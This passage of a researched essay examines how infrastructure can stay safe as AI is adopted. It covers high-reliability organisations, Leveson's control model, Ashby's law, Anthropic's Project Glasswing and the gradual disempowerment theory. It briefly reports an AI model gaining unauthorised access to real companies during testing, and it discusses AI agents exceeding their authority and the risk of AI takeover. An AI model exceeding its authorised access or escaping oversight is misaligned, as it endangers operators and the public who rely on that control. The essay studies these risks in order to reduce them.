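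All this took time and money. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly rose. The crews' knowledge was also hard to transfer. A computer system called ZOG, installed on the *Carl Vinson*, needed almost complete information about how the ship worked. Nobody had it, because crews had learned so much on the job and written little of it down. An AI adviser trained on a power company's manuals would probably have a similar gap.

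### What the Berkeley group concluded

La Porte and Paula Consolini found in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that these organisations follow the normal chain of command in quiet periods. When the pace rises, decisions pass to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank, and in an emergency everyone takes up a rehearsed role. The organisations reward people for reporting errors and near misses, including their own. They also build in redundancy, so that another person or machine can do a task if the first one fails.

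These organisations offer an answer to Perrow's problem of command because they switched between central and local control as conditions changed. The group's method was also new. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits the group with encouraging researchers to study normal operations, when most earlier work had started from disasters.

Naval flying has become safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the Navy also changed its ships and aircraft in those decades, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the habits the Berkeley group described.

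Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, the safety engineers who criticised Perrow's pessimism, were equally critical of the Berkeley group's optimism. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), they argue that the group chose organisations with good safety records and then credited those records to the organisations' habits. They also doubt that the systems were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes, and a peacetime aircraft carrier can delay or divert its jets.

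Their most serious objection for infrastructure is that these organisations' technology changed slowly. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and used stable technology. Carriers adopted improvements such as the angled flight deck over long periods. A utility that installs new software every month, some of it written by AI, has much less opportunity to learn from experience.

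The sailor's power to stop a landing is also a special case. Leveson and colleagues point out that sailors on deck can only call a landing off, which is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At busy airports, some pilots who abandoned a landing came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The problem is worse on power grids, as the disconnections of generators in Chile and Iberia showed. A grid operator who gives staff or software the authority to "stop if in doubt" has to know how stopping will affect everyone else.

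A good record in one unit may also be poor evidence about the rest of the company. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same school, cautions that the original research looked at parts of larger organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. The Berkeley group had studied how PG&E managed its grid. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which started when a worn hook broke on one of its ageing transmission lines. Skilled control-room staff could not make up for the failure to replace that hook.

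### Sagan's nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. The armed forces had money, discipline, intensive training and every reason to avoid an accident, so the Berkeley group's ideas should have worked well there. But Sagan found a long series of near misses that the public knew little or nothing about.

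One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded and ordered interceptors into the air. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft believing that war had begun, and an officer had to drive towards the runway to stop them.

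In another case, the Air Force added redundancy by keeping a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the bomber would help them tell a technical fault from an attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar station, the crash could have looked like an attack.

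Sagan thought such organisations also learned badly. Officers who feared blame had reason to hide their mistakes, and secrecy kept units from hearing about each other's. This weakens the high-reliability case more than the accidents do, because honest reporting is supposed to make these organisations safe.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan was attacking a straw man. The Berkeley group had described how certain organisations worked and had never promised that they would be free of accidents. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but Leveson and colleagues say that the near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or strong defences, and that neither theory provides a way to decide which.

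One way to decide is to ask what stopped each incident. An incident stopped by a barrier that someone had designed and tested is evidence of a robust system, while one stopped because an officer happened to reach a runway in time is mostly evidence of luck. The same test applies to the power company Transelec, whose substation crews were a planned fallback, whereas starting the generator by hand was an improvised repair to a fallback that had failed.

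### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that both schools confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses, which it can fail to do even when every component is reliable. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals, as engineers knew it would. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the software treated the signals as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

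Leveson therefore treats accidents as failures of control. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), introduced in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, starts from constraints, which are conditions a system must always meet. For example, the pressure in a reactor must stay below a certain limit. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, enforces the constraint through a feedback loop. It chooses actions using a "process model", its picture of the equipment's current state, and updates that picture when sensors report the results. The loop can break if the picture is wrong, if the feedback is late or missing, or if the action is unsuitable.

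In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) applies this to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. After replacing a reactor's catalyst, operators had to warm the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene to restart it. The constraint was to keep temperature and pressure within safe limits. The operators' process model was wrong because everyone at the plant believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

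The operators also had poor feedback. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and the control room did not display how fast the temperature was rising. Operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. This produced more gas, which raised the pressure. An automatic device then closed the exhaust line to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

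Leveson's loop leads to more useful repairs than a search for failures, which would find little except operators who ignored alarms. These repairs include adding sensors, displaying the rate of heating, stopping the process automatically and retesting the catalyst whenever its composition changes. She draws similar loops for managers and regulators. Shell had seen similar reactions at other sites, but the hazard analysis at Moerdijk did not reflect them, and inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse had not reached the people who needed it before the accident at Three Mile Island.

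Some evidence suggests that strictly enforcing a safety constraint works. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme aims only to keep water out of submarines and to recover the vessel if water gets in. Leveson and colleagues report that in 45 years no submarine loss had involved a failure of hull integrity. They add that few organisations could copy the programme directly, because flooding a submarine never serves another goal, whereas a utility constantly balances safety against cost and supply.

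There is less evidence that Leveson's method finds hazards in advance. Almost any accident can be explained afterwards as a missing constraint, and Leveson acknowledges that few scientific studies compare her method with older ones. In the comparison she considers most useful, an experienced team used the conventional method on a fertiliser plant and recommended 436 actions, but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This shows a gap in the conventional method, but evidence from one plant is not enough to establish how much better another method would be in general.

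Leveson expects AI to make process control harder, because operators will supervise automation they find difficult to follow. Engineers can also use her model to decide what to check before connecting an AI controller to a pump: which constraints it must respect, how it represents the pump's state, how it would detect errors in that representation, and what else could stop it. The second will be the hardest to check, since engineers cannot simply read a neural network's representation of the equipment.

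### AI as a normal technology

The best-known application of this outlook to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people kept control of the technology. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them. Methods may improve very quickly, but adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws adapt. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work to suit it.

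Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. They report that many tools for predicting risks to people still used decades-old statistical methods, partly because users could understand and test them. They also describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Experiences like this make buyers and regulators cautious, which gives engineers time to add monitoring, fail-safes and limits on access.

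The cautious use of AI by electricity companies fits this forecast fairly well. But caution depends partly on policy, and the US national cyber director is already pressing for faster deployment. Unlike electric motors, capable AI agents might also do some of the slow work of adoption themselves, such as connecting old databases or writing the tests that a regulator requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to "nonproliferation", or limits on who can build or obtain powerful models. They think such limits are hard to enforce as costs fall. They also argue that limits concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. And a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request. An email that asks someone to click a link may be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They would therefore put more of the defence into email filters and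 browsers.

Two parts of this argument conflict. If safety-critical sectors adopt AI slowly, they will also adopt AI defences slowly, while criminals don't need a regulator's approval. A water company may take months to approve a tool that an attacker can use immediately. Restricting access for a while could give the company time to catch up, even if the restriction later fails. Relying on resilience also assumes that society can withstand the initial damage, which is reasonable for a local power cut but much less so for an engineered pandemic.

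In a September 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI overtaking people within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about the pace of change, but they agreed that AI was a normal technology for the time being, that a system able to do everything people can do would not be, and that nobody should yet give AI control of critical systems. So the optimists' case for safe infrastructure depends partly on leaving out some connections between AI and infrastructure, as Perrow would also have advised.

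### Avoid, defend and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI models to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers release capable systems without safeguards. They argue that societies should therefore also build resilience by intervening at three points after a model is released. Societies can avoid a harmful use, defend against it so that it does no harm, or remedy the harm so that it does not spread.

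Suppose a criminal group wants to use an AI agent to shut down a town's water pumps and demand a ransom. Police can help to deter the attack by tracing and prosecuting such groups, and governments can help by banning ransom payments. If the group attacks anyway, the water company can defend itself by requiring a second proof of identity at login, installing patches promptly, using AI to look for intruders and separating its office network from the pump controls. If the pumps still stop, the company can run them by hand, restore the software from offline backups and send water tankers to hospitals.

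The scheme is useful because it shows gaps in a plan. A company might spend its whole budget on defence and discover during an attack that nobody on the night shift has ever started a pump manually. The scheme is less helpful for deciding how to divide the budget, because that depends on how likely each measure is to work.

A remedy in one sector may also rely on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because roads and railways were disrupted and airline staff could not get to work. The water company's tankers would likewise need fuel, drivers and open roads.

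### Can anyone measure readiness?

A government that wants to rely on resilience needs to know how much it has. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose to measure it with public indicators, as researchers already do for resilience to natural disasters. They divide the indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that expose a country to harm, such as its reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means of responding to a shock, such as emergency teams and the speed at which organisations install patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, including security standards and the training of specialists. AI developers could also use the results, for example to set stricter safeguards on a model in countries poorly prepared for cyberattacks.

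A trial on Australia showed how difficult this is. About 97 per cent of Australians used the internet. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5 per cent had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an average of 19.5 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 per cent of government bodies met Australia's own security requirements in 2024. Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score, and they acknowledge that without a baseline they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough.

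Some of the indicators are also only loosely related to what they are supposed to measure. The trial used the number of people with accounts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals. Australia had 1.8 million account holders, but few of them could repair a pump controller. None of the sample cyber indicators directly measures whether operators have practised running their equipment by hand, which may determine how long a town goes without water. A regulator could test this by ordering a drill and timing it.

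Bengio and colleagues conclude that efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, whereas tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI-related risks. Many have reduced vulnerability to technological failures and improved recovery in other fields, so they may still help with AI. Without better evidence, though, a government cannot yet count on them to replace controls on the models themselves.

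Limited funding may keep the evidence thin. A company pays the full cost of its resilience, but much of the benefit goes to its neighbours and customers, so companies tend to spend too little on it. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in total in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

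## The view that AI is needed to manage the complexity

Simpler designs and well-trained crews both depend on people who can keep up with the system they run. Some engineers, officials and AI companies think human controllers are now too slow and too few to do so, and that AI is part of the remedy. Much of Chile's grid collapsed in about four seconds, and a grid with thousands of small generators gives its operators far more to watch than one with a few large power stations. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, also told S&P Global (2026) that some AI models let bad actors attack systems "in weeks and days, rather than months and years", and that patches must come just as quickly.

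### The law of requisite variety

The theoretical case starts with W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator, in Ashby's sense, is anything that tries to hold an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or a grid operator. Variety is the number of different states that something can take. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby argued that a regulator can hold outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses. He called this the law of requisite variety, and its counting form is short:

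number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose that a town's demand for water can take eight levels, from 1 to 8 units, and that its pumping station has two settings, which supply 4 and 8 units. The operator wants to meet demand with a steady surplus. He or she uses the lower setting when demand is 4 or less and the higher setting otherwise, and in both cases the surplus can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. No other rule can reduce the number of possible surpluses below four, because one of the settings has to serve at least four levels of demand, and each of those produces a different surplus. To keep the surplus constant, the station would need eight settings.

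Engineers often count variety in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so dividing one number of possibilities by another becomes subtracting bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law in this form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. K is buffering, which is any reduction in variety that happens without action by the regulator. The pumping station has 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 bits of outcomes, or four possible outcomes. A storage tank that evened out the difference between neighbouring levels of demand would add one bit of buffering and leave only two outcomes.

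The calculation assumes that, apart from buffering, a given response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. It also treats every difference between outcomes as important. If the town accepts any surplus from 0 to 3, two settings are enough. The operator must know the level of demand before choosing a setting. Without a meter, an operator with eight settings would be guessing. For this reason, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* also interprets the law to mean that the available information limits how well a regulator can select its response. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

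The argument for AI is that infrastructure faces more disturbances as it gains parts, links and attackers. A control room with the same staff and procedures has about as many responses as before, so more disturbances reach customers. Software that reads thousands of sensors and chooses among thousands of settings could increase the number of responses to match.

### Regulators as models

Fourteen years after the book, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant added a second result, now called the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), they measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which reflects how widely they vary and is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest regulator that minimises this entropy follows a fixed mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses.

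The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state of the system, with different results. Shifting towards the response whose result is already more common overall would make the outcomes less scattered, so the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same result, and it can use just one of them for each state without changing the outcomes.

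"Model" is used in a weak sense here. The rule "low setting for 1 to 4, high setting for 5 to 8" counts as a model of the town's demand, although it contains nothing about why people use water. Conant and Ashby also accepted that a needlessly complicated regulator could do equally well without being a model. They assumed that the probabilities of the system's states stay roughly constant, or change slowly enough for the regulator's model to change with them. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good service, because a station that always left the town one unit short would have the lowest possible entropy.

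The paper's distinction between reacting to errors and reacting to causes may be its more useful part for infrastructure. A cow can produce heat after its blood temperature drops, but by then the error has already happened. Nerves in its skin can also detect icy air, so its body starts to compensate before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby showed that a regulator that only reacts to errors can never remove them completely, whereas one that senses causes might. A grid operator who waits for the frequency to fall is reacting to an error, while one with a good forecast of tomorrow's wind is closer to reacting to a cause.

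### What AI has measurably improved

The best-known early result comes from Google's data centres. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2016 that its neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at one site by up to 40 per cent, compared with when operators switched the system off. Its explanation, which was close to Ashby's, was that pumps, chillers, cooling towers and the weather interact in too many ways for engineers to write a rule for every combination.

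At first the system only made recommendations. In 2018 Google let it control the cooling directly. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different actions and chose the one that would use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. A local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out, and operators could return to the older automatic rules at any time. The savings averaged about 30 per cent against the earlier baseline, but Google was measuring its own product. It also owned the building and the servers, so it could tolerate mistakes that a public utility could not.

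In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based model, which was among the best in the world. It reported that the AI model was up to 20 per cent better on many measures. Grids with a lot of wind and solar power depend on such forecasts, which provide the kind of early information about causes that Conant and Ashby valued. But the 20 per cent figure applies only to the measures on which the AI model did best, and it describes weather forecasting, so it does not translate directly into fewer power cuts.

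There is less evidence from the equipment itself. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, write that many US utilities use AI tools to warn plant staff early of equipment problems, but they do not say how many breakdowns this has prevented. That number would be hard to establish, because a utility that replaces a suspect transformer seldom learns when it would have failed. A fair trial would give the warnings to some substations and withhold them from others.

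### Favouring the defence

The case for AI rests on defence as well as better control, because much of the pressure on infrastructure comes from people who attack it. In the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a general strategy called "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Societies would speed up the kinds of technology that make it easier to protect people than to harm them, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

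One of Buterin's examples is Switzerland, whose mountains have long made the country hard to invade. Technology can provide similar protection. He divided defences into those for the physical world, such as resilient infrastructure and protection from disease, and those for information, such as secure software and tools for checking claims. He also wanted defences that do not need a powerful authority to run them, since it might become a threat itself.

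Many tools, including models that find flaws, help both attackers and defenders. One answer is to control who gets them first.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing the model to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

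By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. This comparison does not measure the model against a human team. In a separate search of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, reviewers (nearly all from outside security firms) checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real flaws, but only 62 per cent were confirmed as high or critical.

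Critics doubted how much this proved. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details others needed to judge. The security company VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that the flaws were repaired before attackers reached them.

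Infrastructure was not among the first sectors to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. In May, Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that suppliers of industrial control equipment resented being left out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and sectors including power, water and health care. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) reported that by October the company had merged the project with another programme, for vetted security professionals, into three tiers of access.

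On 8 October Anthropic (2026) started a programme for operational technology in power, water and transport. It provides models, threat research and engineers who work on site. The help goes mainly through companies that already protect or equip utilities, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. This is sensible because a small water company has nobody to spare for thousands of bug reports. But Anthropic had not said who would pay for the computing, according to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026).

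The US government adopted a similar strategy in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump issued on 2 June. It directed officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can divide the work of scanning software, confirm the flaws they find and decide which to fix first.

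The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and at its launch the White House had not named the agency that would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help with setting priorities. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had cut the staff and budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the most experience of this work, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Starks reported that by September Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought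 the deployment of models was "functioning well", without offering a measure of it.

### Does the law lead to AI?

Ashby's inequality is no reason to prefer AI over other remedies. An operator can add responses, but can also add buffering or remove disturbances, as Perrow does in advising operators to build in slack and cut needless connections. A town with a large enough water tank, for example, has less need of a sophisticated pump controller. The Principia Cybernetica article points out that a bacterium copes with complicated surroundings using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, and that most of these blind movements eventually take it somewhere tolerable.

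AI can also help with this kind of simplification. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to shrink the attack surface (the parts of a program that an attacker can reach) of 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake said of this work that shrinking the attack surface is "the one thing that reliably works". When a maintainer closes off a feature that nobody uses, attackers can no longer reach its flaws, including undiscovered ones, and nobody has to write a patch for each one.

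The extra responses also have to be useful. A water company that learns of 500 flaws but can repair only ten a month has not gained 500 responses. The regulator here is the whole chain of people and machines that finds and confirms a flaw, then writes, tests and installs a patch, and the slowest step limits the rest. Anthropic said as early as May that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. On 2 November its public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, out of 37,966 candidates that the model had flagged, by VulnCheck's count, although most of those candidates had not yet gone to the people who could fix them.

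Repairs to infrastructure software are especially slow to test and install. Dragos notes that developers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on office systems, whereas the software that protects industrial equipment stays in service much longer. Sabin found it unclear how the partners in Anthropic's October programme would test and install repairs without disrupting the utilities. From January 2027, Anthropic will also wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that flaws in critical infrastructure cannot always be fixed that fast, and commits Anthropic to agreeing a separate timetable with the vendor. Early access therefore gives a shrinking head start, and the operators who most need that time are the slowest to install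 repairs.

AI can also add disturbances. Cilluffo and Sellers warn that an AI agent authorised to change equipment settings could fail, exceed its authority or be influenced by an attacker. They cite Google's disclosure in September that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three real companies during testing. In the inequality, an AI controller increases both the number of responses and the number of disturbances, and only measurement can show which rises faster. Nobody can make that measurement for a whole country, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a national grid. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls such uses of the law "more art than science".

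Supervising an AI controller raises the same problem one level up. In the terms of Ashby's law of requisite variety, the controller's mistakes are the disturbances and its supervisors are the regulator. The supervisors need enough responses to deal with those mistakes, and enough information to recognise them in time. Yet the controller was installed because people could not keep up. The law cannot settle whether an operator can take over when the controller fails, because that depends on staffing and practice.

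Human experts could not check the findings of Anthropic's model as fast as it produced them. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to the maintainers of open-source projects without a human checking them first. By early November, according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and still had nine to assess. People were still supervising the model, but the work of checking its reports had passed to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

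### The reply from supporters of AI

Supporters answer that refusing AI would not let people manage unaided, because attackers will use the models whether or not utilities do. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. So the fair comparison is between defenders with AI and defenders without it, facing the same attackers. This argument is strong for AI that looks for flaws and intruders, but much weaker for AI that operates valves and breakers, because an attacker's use of AI does not oblige a utility to let a model run its pumps.

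They also expect AI to speed up the slow steps in fixing flaws. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before release. Companies that used Anthropic's publicly available security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their repairing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders" eventually, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly. For a utility, that period could last as long as its oldest equipment, and AI cannot schedule a shutdown or pay for a new controller. A heading in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) describes infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

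The best reply about supervision is that people can supervise an AI controller without matching each of its actions. Google's operators could not have checked every cooling decision, but they set limits beforehand, had a second system enforce them and kept the old rules ready. Supervisors with only a few responses can manage a complicated controller if those responses are safe and work every time. This arrangement suits a data centre because returning to the old rules does little harm beyond using more electricity. On a power grid, disconnecting the controller at the wrong moment could itself be a serious disturbance.

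Cilluffo and Sellers accept most of these conditions. They want the United States to keep its lead in AI, but they would require independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories, strict safeguards before AI enters essential services, and plans to keep those services running when AI fails or has to be disconnected. Where nobody can control a risk adequately, they would let designated authorities limit or suspend development. A utility that followed their advice would have to show that it could run without its AI before relying on it. That would require staff and equipment whose cost automation is usually meant to save.

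## The view that dependence on AI moves control away from the public

People who hold the fourth view expect decisions about what infrastructure is for to pass from the public to AI systems, the companies that supply them, or governments that can give those companies orders. Accountable people might still see what a system was doing, but they would no longer decide what it should do. For example, a town's AI system could run its water pumps perfectly while residents lost their say over their water.

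### How control could slip away without a failure

The fullest version of this argument is the theory of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast with the more familiar story of a sudden AI takeover. The theory starts from why institutions serve people at all. People control institutions explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An institution that treats people badly enough loses the labour and consent it depends on.

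AI that can do people's work removes much of the need for their cooperation. An employer with few staff has little to fear from a strike, and a state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. People can still vote and shop around, but they have less leverage over employers and the state.

Losses of human influence in one part of society then cause losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for political campaigns in its favour. People who come to think of human judgement as slow and unreliable will object less when another office stops using it. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, which they count as an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, so making each system follow its designers' intentions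 would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Suppose a town council owns the local water company. The company buys an AI system to forecast demand, schedule the pumps and plan repairs. The system works well, so the company does not replace operators who retire, and bills fall. A data centre moves in and soon pays more for water, and more in local taxes, than all the households together. The council has cut its staff and uses AI to check the company's plans. Residents who wonder about their bills ask an AI assistant, which gives them an accurate summary of the company's own documents.

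Then a dry summer comes. The company has told its system to minimise economic losses, and an hour without cooling costs the data centre far more than an hour without water costs a household. The system therefore lowers the pressure in people's homes every night, as designed. Thirty years earlier, the pump crews would have lived in those homes, and they could have warned the newspaper or refused to turn the valves. The council can still order the company to put households first, but the data centre's operator may threaten to leave, and nobody at the company knows how to run the network any other way.

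*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the loss of such knowledge as a "capability debt". Organisations immediately see the savings from replacing staff, but only later discover that they needed those people to keep a complex system governable. Control could also start to shift before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. Those teams may win if they are cheaper, even when their work reflects human values less well.

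The water example also shows a weakness in the theory. A law that gave households priority in a drought would prevent the outcome, and councillors who want to be re-elected have a good reason to pass one. The theory holds only if pressure from the data centre, together with a change in what residents regard as normal, outweighs the residents' votes.

### Would people let it happen?

In the rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still own capital. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. People would also remain the audience for culture, so they could refuse to pay for whatever harmed them. Davidson finds it hardest to see how heads of state and of AI companies would lose power if their own AI systems were truthful and did what they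 wanted. These leaders would be few in number and could see the danger coming, so they could agree to avoid it.

Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power among a few people to be much more likely than everyone losing power, unless AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Davidson also suggests that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If the problem is gradual, people would also have time to respond.

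Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes protect people only while a state enforces them, so that protection would depend on the state staying on their side. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a wage, but in that future they could not. Culture also shapes what people want, so people may not reject culture that harms them. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. A minister might likewise have little say over the AI systems in their ministry, which would serve the institution instead.

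The royal example does not fully support Kulveit's argument, because people who are losing power tend to notice. Another participant in the debate pointed out that English kings fought to keep their powers, and that one was executed and another deposed before their successors gave way.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects more generally that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them and organise, which can slow or reverse a trend. He expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming.

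Opposition to data centres in the United States partly supports both sides. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, observe that the opposition crosses party lines, as Jedlička might have predicted. But they think it works best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, forced a settlement and proceeded with construction.

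The disagreement between Kulveit and Davidson matters less for infrastructure than it first appears. Low water pressure is just as bad for a household whether a few shareholders chose it or nobody did. Concentration of power among a few people is also easier to investigate, because companies and governments already exercise this kind of power.

### How a supplier gains leverage

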